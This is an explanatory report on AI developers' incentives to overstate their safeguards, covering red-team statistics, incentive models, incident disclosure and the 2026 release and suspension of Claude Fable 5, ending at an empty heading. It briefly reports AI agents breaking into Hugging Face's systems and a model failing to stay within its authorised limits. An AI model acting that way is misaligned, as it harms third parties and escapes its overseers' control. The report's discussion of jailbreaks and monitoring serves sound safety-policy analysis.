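# Overstated AI safeguards: developers' incentives, and how failures found after release are acted on

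## Safeguards, safety claims and permission to deploy

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build general-purpose systems that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of the same abilities would help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. The companies release the systems with safeguards and publish safeguard claims, which are statements that the safeguards work, to a stated degree, against stated harms. A safeguard claim that goes further than the developer's evidence is an overstatement, whether or not the developer knows it.

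Release often rests on these claims. A company's managers, a government office or a large customer may let a system into use because they accept that its safeguards hold. "Deployment", the usual word for putting a system to use, covers use inside the company as well as release to the public. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argued in January 2025 that inside use carries risks of its own: thieves may steal the model, staff may misuse it, or an AI agent may pursue goals that nobody gave it. A check just before public release comes too late for any of these. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

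### The main kinds of safeguard

Most safeguards belong to one of the six kinds below. The weaknesses listed are largely taken from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

| Safeguard | Everyday example | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A chatbot declines to explain how to make a bomb at home | Attackers keep finding new ways of asking |
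| Filters, or classifiers: smaller AI systems that check requests and answers | A second program cuts off an answer halfway because it has turned into a recipe for a drug | They cost computing power, and some attacks get past them |
| Isolation, or sandboxing | A coding assistant works on a copy of a program, on a machine with no internet connection | The system cannot do jobs that need the outside world |
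| Monitoring | An account asks for stolen passwords again and again, and the provider suspends it | Some misuse looks harmless |
| Limits on access | A company asks for proof of identity before it opens a model's security tools to a customer | A banned user may try to come back under another name |
| Human approval | An AI agent prepares a bank transfer and waits for a person to confirm it | People trust the machine too readily, and cannot keep up with it |

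In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute puts the work of maintaining other safeguards in a separate class, "maintenance safeguards". For example, a developer might pay outsiders who report a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) and then retrain the filter on that jailbreak.

Developers stack several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if a request that gets past the first is no more likely than other harmful requests to get past the second.

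### Three strengths of claim

"We found no failure" describes the result of a test, and it can be true even if the testers looked only briefly. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a model's abilities. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for malicious users from its Llama 3.1 model. The paper calls this statement vague, and without seeing the tests behind it, a reader cannot tell how hard Meta looked.

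"Failures are rare" is an estimate of a rate, so it needs a denominator that specifies how many attempts were made, of what kind and by whom. Anthropic's "over 99%" figure for Claude Fable 5, a model of 2026, is a claim of this sort. A denominator can easily count the wrong thing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the published test results for Claude 2, a much older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported bad results on four of 328 test prompts, but the testers had drawn five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic did not give the number of bad answers. The results therefore omit the rate that concerns users, which is the share of answers that were bad. In a preliminary review of nine such documents, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

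The claim that failure is impossible needs a proof, because no number of successful tests can establish it and one verified failure refutes it. A developer who writes "users can no longer do this" is making the same claim. Researchers are working on mathematical proofs of safety, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these do not yet scale to large models and they assume that test conditions match the conditions of use.

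### The documents that carry the claims

A *safety framework* is a developer's published rulebook for all its most capable models. Under a typical rule, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer adds stronger security and monitoring. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies with such frameworks, and California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026.

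A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a particular model, describing how it trained the model, which tests it ran and what limits it found. The developer does not have to argue in the card that the results are good enough.

A *safety case* makes that argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has four parts: the objective (say, a risk below a certain threshold), the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. A developer who writes a safety case must also defend its own framework by explaining why a model that satisfies the framework's rules poses no unacceptable risk.

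*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary company. Its main claim is that the company's AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a set threshold. That claim depends on several others: that the test requests resemble what real users would ask, that the testers are more competent than the novices they stand in for, that the model behaves in the test as it does in use, and that the company can repair a weakening safeguard within a month. If the company has judged any of these too favourably, it no longer has grounds for the main claim, even if every number in the document is correct.

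The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and engineers there and elsewhere have argued about them for much of that time. Critics say they give false assurance because an adequate one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that much of the AI research borrowing the method starts too late, at release, and treats a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it. An aircraft maker's main argument for safety rests on design decisions made throughout development rather than on the absence of crashes in test flights. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

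### Tests with the safeguards off and on

A developer can test a model with its safeguards off to learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed them all or stolen the model. Testing the same model with its safeguards on shows how much of that ability an ordinary or determined user can still reach.

A test of a model's dangerous knowledge can't replace a test of its safeguards, or vice versa. A model that gives no dangerous help in chemistry with its safeguards on may have good safeguards, or it may know too little chemistry to be dangerous. In the second case, the test doesn't show whether the safeguards would hold on a more knowledgeable successor. Bowen and colleagues showed in 2025 how much the two measures can differ, using two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% on a quiz of hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the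 questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

The researchers used the quiz as a stopgap because they had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, and outsiders seldom do. The public mostly has to take the developer's word for the half of the evidence that comes from such versions, so the researchers want government institutes to have them for testing.

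### Where permission comes from

**The developer's own rules.** Nine of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared set conditions under which the company would halt a planned deployment. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. All twelve frameworks also include provisions for changing the company's rules.

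Where a **licence** is required, the law forbids the use of a product until a public authority approves it, and the authority can withdraw its approval. Driverless cars in California need a permit of this kind, but general-purpose AI models in the United States do not.

**Government consent without a licensing law.** In July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a scheme for evaluating models before release that was officially voluntary, though it was unclear whether it was voluntary in practice. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling the scheme a de facto licensing system, although the administration had not published it. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, complains that the executive disclaims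 any formal vetting but can still block a model or pull it from the market. Cato is a libertarian think tank and opposes such powers on principle, but the power is real, since export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models for almost three weeks in June 2026. It is much less clear what a company must show to keep the government's consent.

Under **release by default**, a developer can release a model without approval unless somebody stops it. This is still the formal position in most of the United States. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary. Bills that would require evaluation before deployment, or a way to suspend a dangerous system, have not become law, and the current and forthcoming state laws deal mainly with publication, incident reports and audits. A developer therefore does not strictly need to make claims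 about its safeguards. But such a claim gives officials and customers a reason not to interfere with the release, and anyone who wants to stop it has to show that the claim is wrong.

### What tests before release can prove

If a safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 300 tests produce no failures, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. They cannot say that the rate is zero, or even much below 1%. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit (3/300 is 1%).

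The number of trials needed rises quickly as the claim gets stronger. By Kaur's figures, a developer needs 299 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 at this standard, about 3,000 for one in 1,000 and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. The largest of the eight public test sets in the same paper has 2,100 items. Such sets are adequate for common failures, and Kaur argues against dismissing them, but they are far too small for rare and catastrophic ones.

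The same formula gives an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. If a filter stops 99% of independent attempts, the chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. After 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95%. To keep it below 5% over 100 attempts, the filter could miss no more than about one attempt in 1,950, and a developer would need some 5,800 tests without a miss to show that it met that limit.

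### Why attackers break the arithmetic

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers read the refusal, change the request and try again, and when something works they reuse it or pass it on. A filter with a 99% score may stop 99 kinds of request every time and miss the hundredth every time. An attacker who never tried the hundredth kind would then always fail, and one who had found it would always succeed, so the 63% figure would be wrong for both.

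Test sets have a similar flaw. Their writers often produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. If prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective number of tests falls to about 29% of the nominal number, so 300 prompts count as fewer than 90 independent ones. The prompts may also be unlike those that real attackers send. Kaur found that two well-known test sets differed measurably from a sample of ordinary users' queries, but had no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, so the difference between test prompts and real attacks remains unmeasured.

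Developers can address part of this by hiring people to attack the system adaptively, which is known as red-teaming. A hundred probes from one expert count as a single trial if each depends on the last reply, but a single good trial can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign would break a bad safeguard nine times in ten and a sound one only once in ten. If such a campaign fails once, that is as much evidence that the safeguard is sound as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a rare fault would give. To know that a red team is this good, a developer has to test it on a system with a known weakness, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports how its testers did on such a test.

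Real attackers may also work longer than the red team. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore gives the red team extra advantages from the start, and recommends keeping it separate from the people who build the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues replace the pass mark with the number of hours a tester needs to get a given number of harmful requests answered. They would keep measuring after release, as new jailbreaks spread, and restrict access to the model if the estimated risk came close to the limit.

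### From a failure to a usable finding

Because tests before release leave so much uncertain, a good deal depends on what happens when a safeguard fails in use. Someone first has to notice the failure. This may be a user, an outside researcher or a victim, but the developer holds the logs and is often the only one able to see a pattern.

Then someone has to verify the failure. An answer that looks like a weapon recipe may be nonsense, and a trick that worked once may not work again. The best check is to compare the answer with the one the same model gives with its safeguards off, and an outsider usually needs the developer's help for that too.

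Next, the verified failure must reach a body with both the power and a reason to act on it. The failure is then a usable finding. That body is the licensing authority if there is a licence, or the developer if the only rules are its own. Finally, the body must order a repair, restrict access or stop the system.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a draft bill, shown by Anthropic to members of Congress, that sets out the steps from finding a risk to suspending a model. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The News International notes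 in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* that these thresholds are high and that the law would regulate Anthropic itself. The judge would have no ground to act on a verified failure below them. The bill is only a proposal, and the Cato Institute finds it unclear which agency judges whether companies have kept the voluntary commitments now in place.

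## Why a developer may gain by overstating its safeguards

Developers write most of the safety claims that their own permission to deploy depends on. A strong claim may get them permission when a modest one would not. The developer has to weigh this gain against the risk that somebody finds the claim false and holds the company responsible. That happens only if a failure leads to a usable finding and the people who receive it act.

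### A small model

Suppose a developer can submit an honest report on its safeguards or an overstated one. It gets permission to release its system, which is worth *V* to it, with probability *h* if the report is honest and a higher probability *o* if the report is overstated. After release, a failure that exposes the overstatement becomes known with probability *d*. If it does, someone with the power to act on it does so with probability *s*, in which case the developer loses *C* in fines, lost sales and repairs.

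On average, overstating brings in an extra (*o* − *h*)*V*. The expected cost is *o* × *d* × *s* × *C*, where *o* appears because a system that never gets permission cannot fail in public. Overstating pays when

(*o* − *h*)*V* > *o* × *d* × *s* × *C*.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any company. Let *h* be 0.5, *o* 0.9, *V* $1 billion, *d* 0.3, *s* 0.2 and *C* $2 billion. The developer gains (0.9 − 0.5) × $1 billion, or $400 million, against an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × $2 billion, or $108 million. If somebody acted on every known failure, *s* would be 1 and the expected cost would rise to $540 million, more than the gain. The expected cost equals the gain when *s* is about 0.74.

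| Change to the example | Gain from overstating | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | $108 million | Yes |
| Somebody acts on every known failure (*s* = 1) | $400 million | $540 million | No |
| Every failure becomes known (*d* = 1) | $400 million | $360 million | Yes |
| The loss is only $1 million (*C* = $1 million) | $400 million | $54,000 | Yes |
| An honest report does almost as well (*h* = 0.85) | $50 million | $108 million | No |
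| Refusal means only a delay that costs a fifth of *V* | $80 million | $108 million | No |

In this example, the expected cost would stay below the gain even if every failure came to light, because four in five would have no consequence for the developer. A larger loss could make up for weak enforcement, but with *d* and *s* unchanged, *C* would have to exceed $7.4 billion. The $1 million in the fourth row is the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. A suspension such as that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is likely to cost a large developer far more.

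As the last two rows show, a developer has little to gain from exaggerating its safeguards if they are already good, or if it can repair a fault and apply again without losing much by the wait. Waiting does more harm in a race, because customers may switch to a rival's better model in the meantime.

The model leaves out a lot, and nobody knows the probabilities in it. Honest developers have failures too, so *C* should count only the extra loss caused by overstating. The model includes harm to other people only where a court, an authority or angry customers turn it into a loss for the company.

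### Why silence survives

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an optimistic argument that sellers with verifiable evidence will end up publishing it, good or bad. Suppose developers' test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a developer can keep its score secret but cannot forge it. If buyers assumed that a silent developer had the average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish. Buyers would then know that the silent developers were below 50 and would assume 25, so every developer above 25 would publish too. This repeats until only the developers with the lowest scores have nothing to gain from publishing.

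The argument holds only if buyers know that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that bad results can stay hidden when buyers do not know this. Suppose that half of all developers have no score and cannot prove that they have none. A silent developer may be hiding a bad result or may simply not have tested. With the same even spread of scores, buyers treat silence as a score of about 41, and every developer that scored below that stays silent. If nine developers in ten have a score, the cut-off falls to about 24. A public register of which tests each developer has run would therefore force some developers to disclose bad results, even if the register contained no results.

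When a safeguard fails, its developer has an excuse for silence that makers of most other products lack, since a detailed account of the failure may help the next attacker. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the developer is silent for this reason or out of embarrassment.

The theory of Grossman and Milgrom also requires buyers to care about what developers disclose and to avoid products whose developers disclose little. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. All but two had a model card, a short document describing the model, and about three quarters of the 500 had fields on safety. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the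 model "may generate harmful content", without the test method, the failures observed or the conditions under which safety breaks down. The number of safety-related words in a card had almost no relation to the model's popularity. Counting words is a crude way to measure disclosure, but the result provides no evidence that users avoid models with little safety disclosure.

In the theory, moreover, developers can hide facts but cannot misstate them. A claim such as "our safeguards are robust" contains no fact that a buyer could check, so a developer with poor results can make it as easily as one with good results.

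### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Another branch of economics studies applicants that must persuade somebody before they can act. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant, such as a drug company, that pays for research step by step to win an evaluator's approval. Each test costs money and may produce unfavorable results, so the applicant has little reason to continue once it has enough evidence to convince the evaluator. Henry and Ottaviani compare the result with what an imaginary statistician would choose after counting both sides' gains and losses. An earlier draft (Henry and Ottaviani, 2014) also covers applicants that strategically withhold findings.

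One of their results supports self-regulation if research is costly enough, because society then does best to leave the decision to the applicant. A developer could cite this to defend deciding for itself when a model is ready. Whether testing is costly enough depends on the kind of test. Running another thousand automated prompts costs little, while months of work by expert attackers may cost a great deal.

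Strict evaluators can also make the problem worse. In Malladi (2020), *Judged in Hindsight*, a regulator knows that others will later judge its decisions with better information, so it limits or delays approvals even when it is not waiting for new information. In the model above, such a regulator lowers *h*. Unless it is equally hard on overstated reports, the gap between *o* and *h* widens, which increases the reward for exaggeration.

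*Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares three ways to regulate an activity: authorisation before it starts, withdrawal after enough bad news, and liability for harm. The paper concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever a regulator uses it. Liability should discourage excessive experimentation with activities that bring small benefits to outsiders, but the law should rule out liability for activities that bring large benefits, because fear of lawsuits would suppress those activities.

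AI developers commonly promise large benefits to society, so this reasoning could support both an easy release and protection from lawsuits. Withdrawal after release would then be the main check on unsafe systems. It works only if evidence of problems accumulates and somebody acts on it. In the illustrative example, only 30% of overstatements come to light, and only a fifth of those lead to action. A developer that has already overstated its safeguards and holds the logs can make that evidence accumulate even more slowly.

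Withdrawal is also disruptive. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose effects on others become clear only after they have begun, when undoing them is costly. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to review such an activity again. Their example is mergers, but the same problem arises with a widely used AI model. Hospitals, banks and software companies may have built it into their work by the time a safeguard fails, and nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. An authority that would have refused to approve a model before release may therefore leave it in use afterwards. A developer that expects this will estimate a low *s*.

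### One supplier and many customers

Safeguards cost money, and the company that pays for them may not receive the full benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In its example, travel agencies use the provider's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation but the provider does not.

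The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can then add safety training of its own before the agencies compete for customers. Extra safety training makes accidents rarer, but each further batch of training data helps less than the one before. The provider gains from a safer model only through a higher fee, and the agencies keep part of the gain when they bargain.

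Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the agencies pay by subscription and the provider has half the bargaining power. Suppose also that the provider's training data is less useful for the agencies' specialised tasks, so that *n* of its examples are only as useful as √*n* examples collected by an agency. If the agencies still do some safety training themselves, then under Tsoy's formulas the provider buys only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the whole industry's profit. The agencies make up the shortfall with their own data, at greater expense. If they rely entirely on the provider, the shortfall remains, and the product can be less safe than would be best for the industry as a whole.

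Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. Each tries to win business from the others, and they generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety does not reduce investment, though a strict one may drive the provider out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a simpler economic model and find that a weak minimum can reduce safety if it applies only to the firms that adapt an AI model. The original provider can then cut its own safety spending and leave those firms to meet the standard, and the final product may be less safe than with no rule. In the same economic model, suitable standards for both the provider and the firms can improve safety and leave both better off. Tsoy attributes the difference between the two results to his more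 detailed treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

Neither model is about lying. If the agencies could see only the provider's safety claims, the provider could charge for training it had never done and would have even less reason to invest. Tsoy assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly and that the provider is not liable for accidents, although he reports similar results when it is. He deals with ordinary errors rather than catastrophes.

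### Overstatement without deceit

A developer can overstate its safeguards without doing any of these calculations or writing a false sentence. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attacks. In a test of 100 prompts, its score will typically vary by chance by about three points in either direction. The developer runs ten such tests with slightly different prompts and settings, and publishes the best result. On average, the best of the ten shows 94.3%, so readers see a failure rate of 5.7% when the real rate is 10%.

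The effect is greater if release depends on a pass mark. With a pass mark of 95%, this filter would pass a single test about 6% of the time, and at least one of ten tests about 45% of the time. A team that adjusts the filter after each failed test and stops at the first pass is making the same selection. Even if no adjustment helps, the team has an even chance of passing within twelve rounds.

Each decision to discard a test may look reasonable when the team makes it, because one test used odd prompts, another had a faulty grader, and a third ran on last week's version. The published claim is still an overstatement, because the developer has all ten results and reports only the most favorable. To correct this, the developer can settle on a version, commit to publishing the result of one fresh test, and then run it. That result will again be 90% on average. The developer can also publish the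 number of tests it ran.

Readers may not correct for overstatement. In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers could use private information to choose a favourable sample and so win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved as game theory predicts, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions.

People who test their own work can make a related error. The builders of a filter have trained it against the attacks they thought of, and they are likely to think of the same attacks when they write a test. They may also check bad results more closely than good ones. Suppose a team rechecks the ten answers marked as failures and finds that three were harmless, which raises the score from 90% to 93%. If it had also rechecked the ninety answers marked as safe, it might have found three harmful ones, which would have returned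 the score to 90%. This is one reason Google DeepMind advises keeping the attackers separate from the people who build the safeguards.

A release date strengthens these habits. A bad result a week before launch threatens everyone's plans, so people look harder for a fault in the test than they would after a good result. The date also leaves less time to look for failures, so a claim of "we found no failure" rests on a shorter search.

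### How few incidents reach investors

The small model sets *s* to 0.2 without evidence, and no study measures it for AI safeguards. Research on company filings shows that one possible consequence, investors learning about a particular failure from the company's official reports, is rare. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, and were able to match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, over the following twelve months.

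Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in the filings as identifiable events. For three more, companies reported a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. Chincholikar and Chawla moved one of these three into the first group after a second look. For 278 incidents, the company had written only about the same kind of technology or harm, and just 84 of those passages matched both. The researchers found nothing related to the remaining 22.

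The few cases that did appear involved money or formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million in connection with its driverless-car company, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI, which produces text or images, appeared even in the broader sense. Nor did any of the 58 incidents in which the listed company had only developed the system and someone else had put it to use, though seven disclosures are too few to establish a pattern.

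The figures do not show that any company broke the law. American companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many of the incidents may not have met that test. Investors may also have learned of the incidents from the press, which was the source of most entries in the database. The study omits failures that never became public, and it omits private companies, which in those years included OpenAI and Anthropic.

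A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,901 incidents with the risks companies disclosed in their filings before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor afterwards. The share fell when broader categories were used, but it was still 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted as disclosure. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

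The companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, including errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or to democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this gap to whether the company itself faces consequences. A breach hurts the company directly, and people who suffer discrimination may be able to sue, but when a harm is spread over a whole society, no single victim can hold the company to account. In the small model, *C* is close to zero for such harms, however large they are.

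### What holds developers back

**Reputation** is the most general restraint. Fortune (2025) reported that 38% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had warned investors that AI could damage their reputations. Forty-five companies mentioned the risk of promising too much or falling short of expectations, which suggests that they had at least considered the harm exaggeration could do them, since they wrote this in a legal document.

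A developer that releases models regularly has more to lose than one with a single product. Suppose that an exposed overstatement lowers the chance of approval for each later honest report from 0.5 to 0.3. Each later release worth $1 billion then loses $200 million in expected value, and ten such releases lose $2 billion, which equals *C* in the example. Customers can also leave without waiting for an authority to act. If they reacted to every known failure, *s* would in effect be 1, and honesty would be more profitable than overstatement.

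Customers can punish a developer for overstating its safeguards only if they can distinguish overstatement from bad luck. Even a good filter sometimes fails, so punishing every failure equally would hurt honest developers along with dishonest ones. Someone has to investigate to tell them apart. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) include journalists and other commentators in a game with developers, users and regulators. If a commentator pays for a proper investigation, users learn which systems are unsafe and do not adopt them, so the unsafe developer earns nothing. But investigations are expensive, and commentators can also recommend a system without one. In the game, a paid investigation always reaches the truth, which is optimistic for safeguards whose logs only the developer can read.

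There is some evidence that public exposure changes companies' behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and in which AI providers reduced unequal error rates after an outside audit published them. However, the attacks that an AI safeguard should have stopped are harder to count than mine injuries.

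**Liability** raises *C* directly, and an injured person can bring a claim even if no regulator takes an interest. It works best when the harm is large, the victim is identifiable and the link to the developer is clear. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, and beyond that point a larger potential loss would not add to the deterrent.

A developer may also have reasons to exaggerate danger. A company that calls its model dangerous advertises how capable it is. It may also hope for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, want an excuse for limiting access, or want to be able to say later that it gave a warning. One deterrent is that the company's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards for a more dangerous model. But a company that exaggerates the danger may still overstate its safeguards, since the most attractive message may be that the model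 is extremely dangerous and the safeguards contain it.

Developers sometimes shelve a model because of their own test results. On September 28, 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI thus delayed income from a finished product because of evidence that outsiders did not have and might not have found before release.

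This counts against the theory that developers always say whatever wins permission, but it is weaker evidence about how they behave in ordinary times. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, so OpenAI had reason to expect that another failure would become known and that somebody would act on it. OpenAI had also begun releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so by holding back the successor it gave up only the difference in value between the two models. That difference was probably much less than the value of having a leading model to sell.

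## Claude Fable 5: released, suspended and restored in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched it off three days later, after the American government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic restored it on July 1 with an extra filter. The government had acted about a day after the Treasury secretary heard of a failure in the safeguards, before anybody had agreed how serious it was. In the small model above, by contrast, developers often face little penalty for overstating because so few people act on a known failure.

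### One model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) and writing exploits (code that uses them). Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers found the flaws. On June 2 it announced about 150 more partners. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of June 9, restated Anthropic's condition that a wider release required safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse".

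That day it launched two products built on one model. It released Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, only to Glasswing partners, and put Fable 5, which had them, on general sale. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens when a user seems to be collecting answers to train a rival model.

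The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, describes its cybersecurity classifiers. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, taking the probe's result into account. Fable 5 had other safeguards besides its classifiers. Anthropic had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, searched past use for patterns of misuse, and began storing all traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks.

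Anthropic was willing to sell the model to anyone only because of these measures. Without them, it wrote, the model's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage", and it otherwise reserved the model for about 200 organisations.

No licensing law applied, so Anthropic decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On June 2, a week before the launch, President Trump issued an executive order that addressed government access to advanced AI models before release and set up an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked closely with several departments while they developed the approach behind the order. When officials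 decided to stop Fable 5, however, they used export-control law.

### What Anthropic claimed at launch

The announcement's broadest claim was that Anthropic had made the model "safe for general use", with safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". Seven days earlier, the company had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that such a release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop".

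Both statements can be accurate only if the decisive work was finished in the week between them. That is possible, since Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. But it also says that outsiders and its own staff had been attacking the safeguards for weeks before launch, so something close to the final version probably existed on June 2. If so, the earlier post understated the safeguards or the later one overstated them.

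The later post's main evidence came from red-teaming. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for successful attacks, "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. On June 12, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic put the total testing time at "thousands of hours", counting work by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own teams.

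If skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, and find none in 1,000 hours, the rule of thumb given earlier (three divided by the number of trials) puts that rate below about three per 1,000 hours, or one in 333 hours. A hundred attackers each working 40 hours a week put in 4,000 hours. At the highest rate compatible with the bug bounty, they would find about 12 universal jailbreaks in a week. If the testers had found none in 3,000 hours, the attackers would find at most about four.

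The true rate may be much lower, and most attackers are less skilled than professional testers. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale, and did not promise that nobody would succeed. Hours of expert work are a good way to measure whether it met that aim, and Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring safeguards this way. But Anthropic gave no estimate of how many hours a universal jailbreak would take.

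Anthropic disclosed in the announcement that the British institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. This result was unfavourable, but it was the most informative one in the announcement, because an expert team's partial success in a short time is better evidence of how long a full jailbreak would take than a larger number of hours spent by testers of unknown skill. Anthropic's statement of June 12, three days later, was accurate but less candid. In it, Anthropic named the institute among the testers and wrote that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, but did not mention the institute's progress.

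In another test, by an unnamed outside partner, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests on planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic did not give the number of requests in the announcement. The requests were "single-turn", meaning the tester did not react to the model's answer and try again, as a real attacker would.

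Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards were perfect. Its announcement said it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". On June 12 it added that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and said it had stated this clearly at launch. The announcement was clear about universal jailbreaks, but it mentioned narrow ones, the kind that led to the shutdown, only in passing in a footnote.

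### From Amazon's test to the shutdown

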